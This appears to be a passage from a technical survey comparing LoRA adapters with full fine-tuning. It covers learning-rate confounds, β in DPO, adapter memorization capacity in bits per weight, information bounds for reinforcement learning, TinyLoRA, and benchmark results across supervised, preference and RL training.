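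Alderete and colleagues did not search for the best learning rates for their decoder, a model that reads text from left to right. At the preset rates, full fine-tuning scored 81.3 per cent and LoRA 78.7 per cent when the model wrote only a verdict. When the model was trained to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, full fine-tuning scored 82.6 per cent and LoRA 82.7 per cent. Adding a fixed sentence of similar length did not help LoRA, while adding reasons taken from other prompts gave about half of the gain. Part of LoRA's improvement may reflect a badly tuned baseline, because halving the learning rate alone raised its verdict-only score by 1.67 points. A larger problem was that, outside their training data, all of the trained classifiers flagged 27 to 66 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with under 3 per cent for an untrained 8B model with suitable instructions.

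Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants. The best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but the best scores were within one or two per cent of each other. A two-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, measured at learning rates taken from other work, is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

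### β and gradient scale in DPO

In preference training, β can act as a second learning rate. Let Δ be the log-probability that the preferred answer has gained over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope with respect to Δ is −β·σ(−βΔ). Training starts at Δ = 0 with a slope of −β/2, so halving β halves every initial gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that the first gradients of a 4B model were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a 20-fold range of β.

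A small β thus lets the model move further from the reference model but also slows that movement. Under plain gradient descent, the slowdown can be large enough to leave the model closer to the reference model. In Kruzhilov's runs, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at much smaller values the model hardly moved. Kruzhilov explains this with a tolerance τ, the slope below which further training on a pair has no noticeable effect. If β is below 2τ, training has no noticeable effect from the start, and the model moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ.

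The tolerance τ is inversely proportional to η·g², where g is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to all trainable weights. LoRA and full fine-tuning train different sets of weights, so g generally differs between them. The same β could therefore leave a LoRA run stuck near its starting point but allow a full fine-tuning run to learn, or the reverse. Kruzhilov trained only with LoRA, so this is an inference from the formula.

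Adam hides most of the effect. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the factor β cancels. The exception is when gradients are so small that ε, a constant of about 10⁻⁸ that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, dominates the sum. Kruzhilov estimates that this happens below

β_crit ≈ ε · β₀ · √d / G

where d is the number of trainable weights and G is the gradient norm logged in a run with β = β₀. For an adapter with 33 million weights on the 4B model, the threshold at the start of training was about 0.00000065. Full fine-tuning has about 120 times as many trainable weights, which would raise the threshold 11-fold if G stayed the same. G would probably rise too, since it sums over more weights. The usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are thousands of times higher in either case, so with Adam this mechanism should rarely separate the two methods.

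β also affects how to read the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared two runs under plain gradient descent, one with β = 0.01 and one with double the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on a chat benchmark by 14 percentage points. If a developer tunes β separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, the KL divergence or Δ can show which model has changed more, but the loss cannot. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which keeps the same optimum but stops β from affecting the size of the initial gradients.

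### Does low rank limit drift in reinforcement learning?

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, argue that low rank may do some of the work of the KL penalty by itself. To a first approximation, training changes the model's output scores by B₀·ΔA·x + ΔB·A₀·x, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices. The changes ΔA and ΔB have rank at most r, and the Frobenius norm of such a matrix is at most √r times its largest singular value. For an input x of k numbers with a typical size of 1, the change in any score is then at most about

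μ = √(r·k) · (‖B₀‖·‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖·‖ΔB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most μ·e^μ, a limit that rises with r.

The derivation covers a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, plain gradient descent and small changes. It starts B at random values, whereas standard LoRA starts it at zero, and it omits the factor α/r. Rottman and colleagues present it as intuition and not as a guarantee for a full language model. The factor √r is avoidable even in this setting, because a matrix's largest singular value limits how much it can stretch an input, whatever its rank. Without √r, the upper limit depends on rank mainly through the size of the random starting matrices, which grows slowly at ordinary ranks. An upper limit also does not predict how far a high-rank run will actually drift.

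Rottman and colleagues tested the idea with GRPO on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, using 300 training steps on school mathematics and one random seed. The KL divergence rose with rank on all three, and was roughly ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. Removing the KL penalty from the LoRA runs made little difference to accuracy and shortened training by about 5 to 11 per cent. On the 1B model, LoRA at rank 16 had about a tenth of the KL divergence of full fine-tuning, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the fully fine-tuned model's reward collapsed to zero, while LoRA's stayed just below 4.

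The study reports only one learning rate, 0.000005, which makes learning rate a serious confound. If full fine-tuning also used that rate, LoRA ran at about a tenth of its comparable rate, and smaller steps alone could explain why LoRA drifted less and did not collapse. Step size could also explain the trend across ranks if the factor multiplying BA did not shrink as the rank grew. Comparing the methods at equal reward, each at its own best learning rate, would separate the effects of rank and step size.

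## How much information an adapter can hold and how much training supplies

To work out an adapter's capacity from its number of weights, we need to know how much information each weight can store. Researchers measure this by training a model to memorize random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, use sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from 2,048 options. Writing down one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. A model that assigns the sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. The saving,

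memorized bits = max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

must be information that the model stored during training. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code takes 64 bits and the model has memorized 640. Adding up the savings over the training set gives a total, and the capacity is the largest total over several dataset sizes.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, developed this method for whole models. Their GPT-style models stored an average of 3.83 bits per parameter in 32-bit precision and 3.51 in 16-bit, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent to capacity. However, a similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

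### Bits per adapter weight

Tan and colleagues pretrained a model with 2.2 million weights on Wikipedia text, froze it and trained adapters on random sequences for up to 256,000 steps. They varied the adapters' rank and their placement across attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

| Weights trained | Number | Bits per weight |
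|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, less than full fine-tuning of the same model. The full fine-tuning result is close to the earlier figure of 3.83, which suggests that the set-up works.

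Among the three adapters with almost the same number of weights, the MLP adapter stored 51 per cent more information per weight than the attention adapter. The attention adapter had the higher rank, so rank can't explain the difference. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal state at a position, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

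When adapters were on the same layers, the information they stored grew faster than their number of weights. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 on all layers multiplied the number of weights by 16 and the stored bits by about 23.

The frozen model also affects how much an adapter stores. A rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per weight on the pretrained model after 64,000 steps but only 0.71 on a model with random weights. The random model's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2 per cent, which limited the saving to roughly half of the 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one, so pretraining did not create extra room for random data.

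The measurements are less certain for larger pretrained models. Rank-1 adapters on all layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.22 and 2.00 bits per weight after 16,000 steps. A longer run on the 0.5B model reached 2.53 bits per weight after 64,000 steps, and the figure was still rising. An MLP adapter on the same model stored 2.27 bits per weight, while an attention adapter of nearly equal size stored 0.53. The attention adapter stored nothing at a higher learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

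Pretrained models also start out worse than uniform guessing on random text. Qwen2.5-0.5B initially needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, 364 more than uniform guessing, and the measure stays at zero until training has removed that excess. With 6,400 sequences, the adapter reduced the figure to about 840 bits, still above the 704 bits of uniform guessing, so the reading was zero. Three older Pythia models, two of which started with a much larger excess, gave readings of only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per weight.

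These figures are all lower bounds, since other optimizers or longer training might store more. The runs that measured capacity on Qwen and Pythia had one seed each. Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion weights, so applying two bits per weight to an 8B model is an extrapolation. At two bits per weight, the rank-16 adapter with 43 million weights would hold about 86 million bits, or 11 megabytes, and a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights would hold about 6 million bits.

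### What supervised text supplies

The information in a supervised dataset can be estimated from the length of the message needed to send it to someone who has the same starting model. The sender encodes each batch with the current model and then trains on it, and the receiver decodes the batch and trains in the same way. The message's length is the total loss over the first pass through the data. Thinking Machines note that this loss is usually around 1 bit per token for language model datasets, so 100 million tokens supply up to about 100 million bits.

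At two bits per weight, the rank-16 adapter falls slightly short of this amount. At the same rate, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 per cent of the dataset, and a rank-256 adapter, which has 700 million weights, could hold the dataset 14 times over. At the 3.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured for rank 16 on their small model, the rank-16 adapter would hold 146 million bits, which is more than enough for the dataset.

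Useful learning requires much less capacity than memorizing every word, which these comparisons assume the adapter has to do. Much of the one bit per token comes from unpredictable wording that the model does not need to reproduce, and a rule that improves thousands of predictions may take only a few bits to store. Nobody has a good way to measure how many bits a realistic supervised task needs, and Thinking Machines list this as an open question. When an adapter runs out of capacity, the loss keeps falling but more slowly.

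### One bit per episode

Policy-gradient training supplies far less information about the task, according to an argument by Thinking Machines. Let R be the unknown reward function and h the training history, including the current model. One episode, meaning one sampled answer and its reward, produces the update G = S·A, where S = ∇log π(y|x) depends on the sampled answer and A is the advantage. Write I for the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity. Then

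I(G; R | h) ≤ I(S, A; R | h) = I(A; R | S, h) ≤ H(A)

The first step holds because G is computed from S and A, and computation cannot add information about R. The second holds because the model samples its answer before any reward arrives, so S alone gives no new information about R. The last holds because a quantity cannot contain more bits of information about R than are needed to record the quantity itself.

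If the reward is simply right or wrong and the baseline is fixed, H(A) depends on the success rate q:

H(A) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from such rewards. In GRPO, the baseline depends on the other answers in the group, but all the advantages in a group of 32 are calculated from 32 right-or-wrong rewards, so the group supplies at most 32 bits.

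Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. These 320,000 episodes supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights, so it could hold about 19 times that amount at two bits per weight, and nearly seven times at the lowest Pythia reading. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which would supply at most 5.3 million bits. That is barely within the estimated capacity of a rank-1 adapter on an 8B model.

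The bound covers information about the reward. Information about the sampled text also enters the update through S, but the bound does not cover it. Tan and colleagues tested this difference by training the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO.

Supervised training and GRPO both raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 77 per cent to around 94 or 95. The researchers measured how much better each adapter compressed its training answers than unseen ones, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. The supervised adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million weights. The GRPO adapter stored some information about its examples because the model often sampled the right answer, and each rewarded sample contained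 that answer in full.

In the second task, the model had to return a field from a personnel record in the prompt. Tan and colleagues planted secrets among the training examples, such as a random code for a named user, whose answers appeared only as training targets. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 per cent of the information in eight-digit codes. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits. Training stored 4.5 of them when the code appeared once in the dataset, seen over three passes, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

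GRPO stored none of the secrets by this measure. It never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so it never received a reward for one. Even for two-digit codes that appeared 64 times, only 0 to 10 of 1,536 sampled answers matched. GRPO ran at a tenth of the supervised learning rate and with a KL penalty, which may explain part of the difference on addition. These settings cannot explain the failure on eight-digit codes, because changing the learning rate does not help when no sampled answer earns a reward.

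A few bits can still produce large improvements if they are relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that most of the bits in next-token training concern incidental wording, while a reward bit concerns only success at the task. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the base model is only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, and fails when the model would have to learn a language from scratch.

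If adapter capacity were the limit, denser rewards should need higher ranks. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project that used a 1.7B model with one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases, and Gernitis concluded that the capacity hypothesis was false. But each run used only 1,600 sampled answers of at most 1,536 tokens. At one bit per token, that is at most 2.5 million bits, and a rank-1 adapter on this model should hold roughly 2.2 million. The experiment probably never supplied more information than the smallest adapter could hold.

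### Sixty thousand preference pairs

A preference label says which of two answers is better, so it carries at most one bit. By that count, 60,000 pairs supply at most 60,000 bits, or 1 per cent of what the rank-1 adapter on an 8B model should hold. But the argument for reinforcement learning does not carry over to most DPO datasets. With Δ again standing for the preferred answer's gain in log-probability over the rejected one, the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

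−β·σ(−βΔ)·[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

A preference pair includes the full text of both answers. If people or other models wrote them, the model can learn from that text regardless of how the answers are labelled. In policy-gradient training, the model writes the answers itself, so their text contains no outside information.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what this teaches. If the preferred answers follow a distribution π⁺ and the rejected ones independently follow π⁻, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

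π_ref · (π⁺/π⁻)^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π⁻ cancels π_ref, and the best possible model exactly reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, which is also the goal of supervised fine-tuning on those answers. Pan and colleagues derive that when β is small and the current model keeps generating new rejected answers, the DPO gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers plus a KL penalty.

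Their experiments on an 8B model are consistent with this. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 per cent on a chat benchmark. After training on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, it scored 37.6 per cent with this form of DPO and 35.8 per cent with supervised training on the preferred answers.

Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment that bears more directly on the label count. They kept the prompts and the worst answers fixed and changed only the quality of the preferred answers. The chat score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent, although every version of the dataset had one label per pair. When they kept the best preferred answers and changed the rejected ones, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

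There is also direct evidence that preference training stores texts. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) trained models on 3,562 code examples with IPO, a close relative of DPO. They counted an example as memorized if the model could complete it almost word for word and a control model could not. The IPO models memorized 18 to 20 per cent of the examples. When they used the same examples only to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, the final model memorized 0.9 per cent. The two pipelines used different base models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. IPO models memorized only 0.6 per cent of a second set of examples, which contained invented personal file paths.

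If each answer in the 60,000 pairs has 300 tokens, the dataset contains 36 million tokens. At one bit per token, it could supply up to 36 million bits, or 600 times the label count. A rank-16 adapter on an 8B model should have room for all of it. A rank-1 adapter has ample room for the labels but only about a sixth of the capacity it would need for the texts. The actual amount of information is probably well below 36 million bits, for the same reasons as with supervised data. The text count also doesn't cover everything that training changes. When DPO makes both answers less likely, the lost probability shifts to texts that are not in the dataset, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out.

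If the starting model wrote both answers, the information in a pair is closer to what the label alone supplies, which is at most one bit. A pair can supply more if someone chose its answers from a larger set of samples. For example, picking the best and worst of four samples is a choice among 12 possibilities, which supplies up to 3.6 bits.

### Reasoning gains from 13 parameters

Even rank 1 may be far more than some tasks need. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which replaces the trained matrices with

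W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here Σ holds the largest singular values of the frozen matrix W (two of them in the main experiments), and U and V hold the corresponding singular vectors. The matrices P are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

Training 13 parameters (208 bits at 16-bit precision) with GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's text puts the model's score before GRPO at 76 per cent, but its results table lists 88.2 per cent for this model and 76.0 per cent for a smaller one.

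The results after training on harder problems are more informative. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Training 196 parameters therefore gave 87 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

The estimate of one bit per episode is an upper limit on the information training supplies, and a task can need hundreds of times less. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes, which makes 90,000 episodes and up to 90,000 bits. The adapter could hold at most 208 bits.

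The number of trained parameters needed depends heavily on what the model already knows. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All of the experiments concern mathematics, so they provide little evidence about tasks that require new facts.

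Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO at these sizes. It scored 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84 with 120, while GRPO scored 91 and 95. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant details in a written solution, which supervised training cannot tell apart from the useful ones. But the supervised solutions also came from outside the model, so the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the solutions.

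In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained 4B teachers with reinforcement learning and rank-64 adapters. TinyLoRA students then sampled their own answers and learned from the teachers' probabilities for every token. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Dense token-by-token training can thus work in a very small adapter, at least when the student writes the answers.

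### Why storage does not settle speed or generalization

Zhu and colleagues also trained TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the resulting model earned about 10 per cent less reward than the distilled student after the same number of steps. Even when a tiny adapter can hold a solution, it may be hard to find that solution by training the adapter directly.

Capacity measurements also allow far more repetition than ordinary fine-tuning. To reach 3.40 bits per weight, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on each of 4,096 sequences about 32,000 times, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over its data. An adapter may therefore have room for a dataset but learn it too slowly to be useful. Adding parameters can speed up learning, but the effect varies. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), increasing the trainable parameters from 10,000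 to 100,000 only reduced the number of passes GPT-2 needed to memorize a 1,000-token message from 58 to 45.

Small size does bring one guarantee about generalization. If C is the number of bits needed to write down the finished adapter, m the number of training prompts and n the number of sampled answers per prompt, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

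for new prompts from the same source. Take their 456,285 mathematics prompts, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05. An adapter of 5,000 bits can then lose at most about 7 percentage points on new problems. For one of 6 million bits, the formula allows a loss of more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing. That is no evidence that the larger adapter generalizes badly, because the bound depends only on how many bits the adapter takes up and not on what they encode.

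## Measured performance in supervised, preference and reinforcement training

The most thorough comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning in supervised training comes from Thinking Machines. They trained Llama and Qwen models for one pass over the Tulu 3 demonstrations and over part of the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. They compared loss rather than scoring generated answers, because loss gives cleaner results across many ranks and run lengths.

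### When low ranks fall behind

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same loss curve. The loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps reduced it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Lower ranks followed this curve at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks earliest.

Thinking Machines attributes this to capacity. A model probably first learns habits from demonstrations that help with many tokens, such as the usual format of an answer, and a small adapter has room for those. Later gains depend on details that each help with fewer tokens and take up more space. This explanation fits the order in which the ranks left the curve, but Thinking Machines cannot yet predict the step at which a given rank will leave it.

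Each point on the curves is the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by that step, so one curve can combine several runs. A developer who picks one learning rate in advance may do slightly worse. High-rank LoRA also matched full fine-tuning less closely on the smallest model, which has 1 billion weights, doing better on one dataset and worse on the other.

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in a much larger run. For *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts with written solutions. Full fine-tuning reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, and LoRA at rank 32 trailed it by 13 per cent. The reported compute corresponds to roughly 8 billion training tokens. If each token supplies one bit and each of the adapter's 87 million weights stores two, a single pass over that much text would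 supply more than 40 times the information the adapter should be able to hold. But the run also used large batches, which hurt LoRA at any rank, so capacity may explain only part of the gap.

The learning rate can also cause a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, even a very consistent one. In the safety-classifier study by Alderete and colleagues, ten of the 15 LoRA runs at the preset learning rates scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, but tuning the rates later closed the gap.

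### Why adapting attention alone does worse

Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapters on the attention matrices only, and many later studies followed them. Thinking Machines got far better results with adapters on all layers, and nearly all of the benefit came from the MLP layers. Thinking Machines and, earlier, Biderman and colleagues found that adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results.

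The number of trained weights does not explain the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter at rank 256 had a higher loss than an MLP-only adapter at rank 128, even though it had slightly more trained weights (0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion). The pattern was the same on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of its many MLP blocks. For this model, Thinking Machines gave every MLP block its own adapter at one eighth of the total rank.

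Attention adapters also store less information per weight, according to memorization tests by Tan and colleagues. This cannot fully explain their weaker performance either, because attention-only LoRA also did worse on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a rank-256 adapter has ample capacity.

Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to the weights. A small training step on that token moves the weights by η·gᵢ, which changes the log-probability of another token j by about

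η · (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product therefore measures how much training on one token affects the model's prediction of another. It is a sum over all trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer. LoRA on all layers roughly preserves these dot products, so it learns in much the same way as full fine-tuning. Attention-only LoRA omits the MLP layers' contribution, and raising the rank cannot restore it.

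### Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that LoRA, even at rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs, when each used its best learning rate. The company trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the school problems of GSM8K and on the harder MATH set, with a reward for correct final answers. It avoided Qwen models in this test because these models' mathematical pretraining makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has taught. The algorithm was a plain policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline. Each token's advantage was multiplied by the ratio of the token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the copy that had generated the answer, to correct for differences between the two.

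Thinking Machines then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, training progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning. Scores were also similar on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which were not in the training data. With both methods, the models' reasoning grew longer and began to include backtracking and self-checking.

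Hugging Face reproduced the rank-1 result on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, using GRPO for 500 steps on a mathematics dataset. LoRA and full fine-tuning had about the same average training reward throughout. Hugging Face did not tune the learning rates but followed the tenfold rule, using 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The published comparison covers only training reward, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on separate test problems.

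In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) also found that low ranks were enough, but their high-rank runs failed completely. They trained the Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems.

| LoRA rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% |

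These figures come from one random seed. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3, 77.7 and 64.5 per cent with three different seeds, so the differences between ranks 1 and 64 may well be noise. The failure at high rank is far too large to be noise. Sampling more answers per problem did not fix it, and larger batches made it worse. Rank 64 dropped to 8.7 per cent when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, and a second seed gave nearly the same result.

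Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat think the combination of rank, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule caused the collapse. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all ranks and made a single pass over the data, so larger batches also meant fewer steps. At batch size 256, the runs at rank 64 and above never started to improve. A higher learning rate or a longer run might have helped them. However, every method collapsed with a constant learning rate, which stays high for longer than the decaying rate used in the main runs. Without a separate sweep for each rank, the experiment cannot show whether high ranks are inherently unstable or just needed other settings.

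The study also compared the methods outside mathematics, training on 10,000 logic and other puzzles from the Enigmata dataset. The fully fine-tuned model solved 19.1 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 11.8 per cent for the LoRA model at rank 8. The comparison used a single seed, again without separate tuning. Still, nearly all the evidence for parity at low rank comes from mathematics problems, many of which the base model can already solve some of the time. Parity may not hold where a model has more to learn.

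### When every token gets a score

Some newer methods score every token of the model's own answers instead of giving each answer a single reward. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model provides the scores, and a token scores well if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Thinking Machines Lab applied this to the models from the 400,000-prompt run, and the gap between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning shrank from 13 to 6 per cent.

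In SRPO, which also works token by token, the model scores its own answers using written reflections. Liu and colleagues used SRPO to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA at two ranks.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Full fine-tuning | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| | LoRA, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full fine-tuning | 82.0% | 87.3% |
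| | LoRA, rank 128 | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 78.3% | 85.1% |

On the 8B model, LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8 per cent of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024. This figure somewhat overstates LoRA's gains, because the model could already solve many of the problems before training. Liu and colleagues report the starting model's score as 45.0 per cent in one table and 60.0 in another. Rank 128 achieved 94 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement if the first score is right, or 88 per cent if the second is.

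AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap of 1.6 points is about half a problem. But full fine-tuning was ahead in all four comparisons and rank 128 always beat rank 64, so a small real difference is likely. The learning rate may explain some of it. Liu and colleagues mention only one for mathematics, 0.00001. If they used it for both methods, it was probably too low for LoRA, and LoRA with a separately tuned learning rate might have come closer to full fine-tuning.

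### Preference training

There is much less evidence on preference training. No published study seems to have compared LoRA and full fine-tuning for DPO on general-purpose data, using a model with billions of weights and the best learning rate for each method. The larger comparisons of preference training used reinforcement learning with a reward model and date from before 2025.

In 2023, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* reported PPO results for LLaMA-7B with a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers. Automated judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for a fully fine-tuned model. The researchers lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning, so the fully fine-tuned model was one that another group had released. They trained their LoRA model for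 100 steps, while the released model had received the equivalent of 40. Setting α to 1 instead of 64 lowered LoRA's win rate by about 6 percentage points, far more than the difference between the two methods.

The broadest study is by Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, again with adapters on the attention layers only. For each task, LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same reward model, and a larger PaLM 2 judged the answers. These are the results for the largest of the three:

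| Task and measure | Full | Rank 16 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Helpful answers, win rate | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, win rate | 87.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Summaries of chats, win rate | 73.2% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Correct actions on a phone screen | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

LoRA at rank 16 performed about as well as full fine-tuning overall. At rank 1, it was clearly worse on helpfulness and phone control, so although rank 1 matches full fine-tuning in mathematics, it may not do so when rewards are based on preferences. Using adapters only in the attention layers may have reduced LoRA's performance here.

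Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on larger models and falls marginally short on the smallest. But the gap on the smallest model was more than marginal for Reddit summaries, where the win rate was 48.4 per cent with full fine-tuning and 31.7 with LoRA. LoRA also did worse when they trained Gemini Pro to answer questions about images, raising accuracy by 3.9 points at rank 32 and by about 3 at lower ranks, compared with 5.5 for full fine-tuning.

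Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million weights. They trained it to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using 283,011 examples and running each setting once. After three passes of supervised training, accuracy was 89.2 per cent with full fine-tuning and between 85.2 and 86.3 per cent with LoRA. Rank 16 did worse than ranks 4 and 8, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain LoRA's lower accuracy. With longer training and then DPO, accuracy rose from 89.9 to 90.1 per cent with full fine-tuning and from 87.7 to 88.5 per cent with LoRA at rank 8.

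The learning rates probably favoured full fine-tuning. In supervised training, Feng and Yang gave LoRA a preset rate only four times the one for full fine-tuning. For DPO, they tried three rates, starting each run from the fully fine-tuned model, and used the lowest, 0.000005, for all later DPO runs, including those with LoRA.

The experiment also has little to do with preferences. The model chooses between two labels, and DPO treats the correct one as preferred. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the model's output scores for the correct and the wrong label. The supervised loss is then −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻). Feng and Yang's DPO loss has no reference model, and with two labels it becomes

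−log σ( β · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

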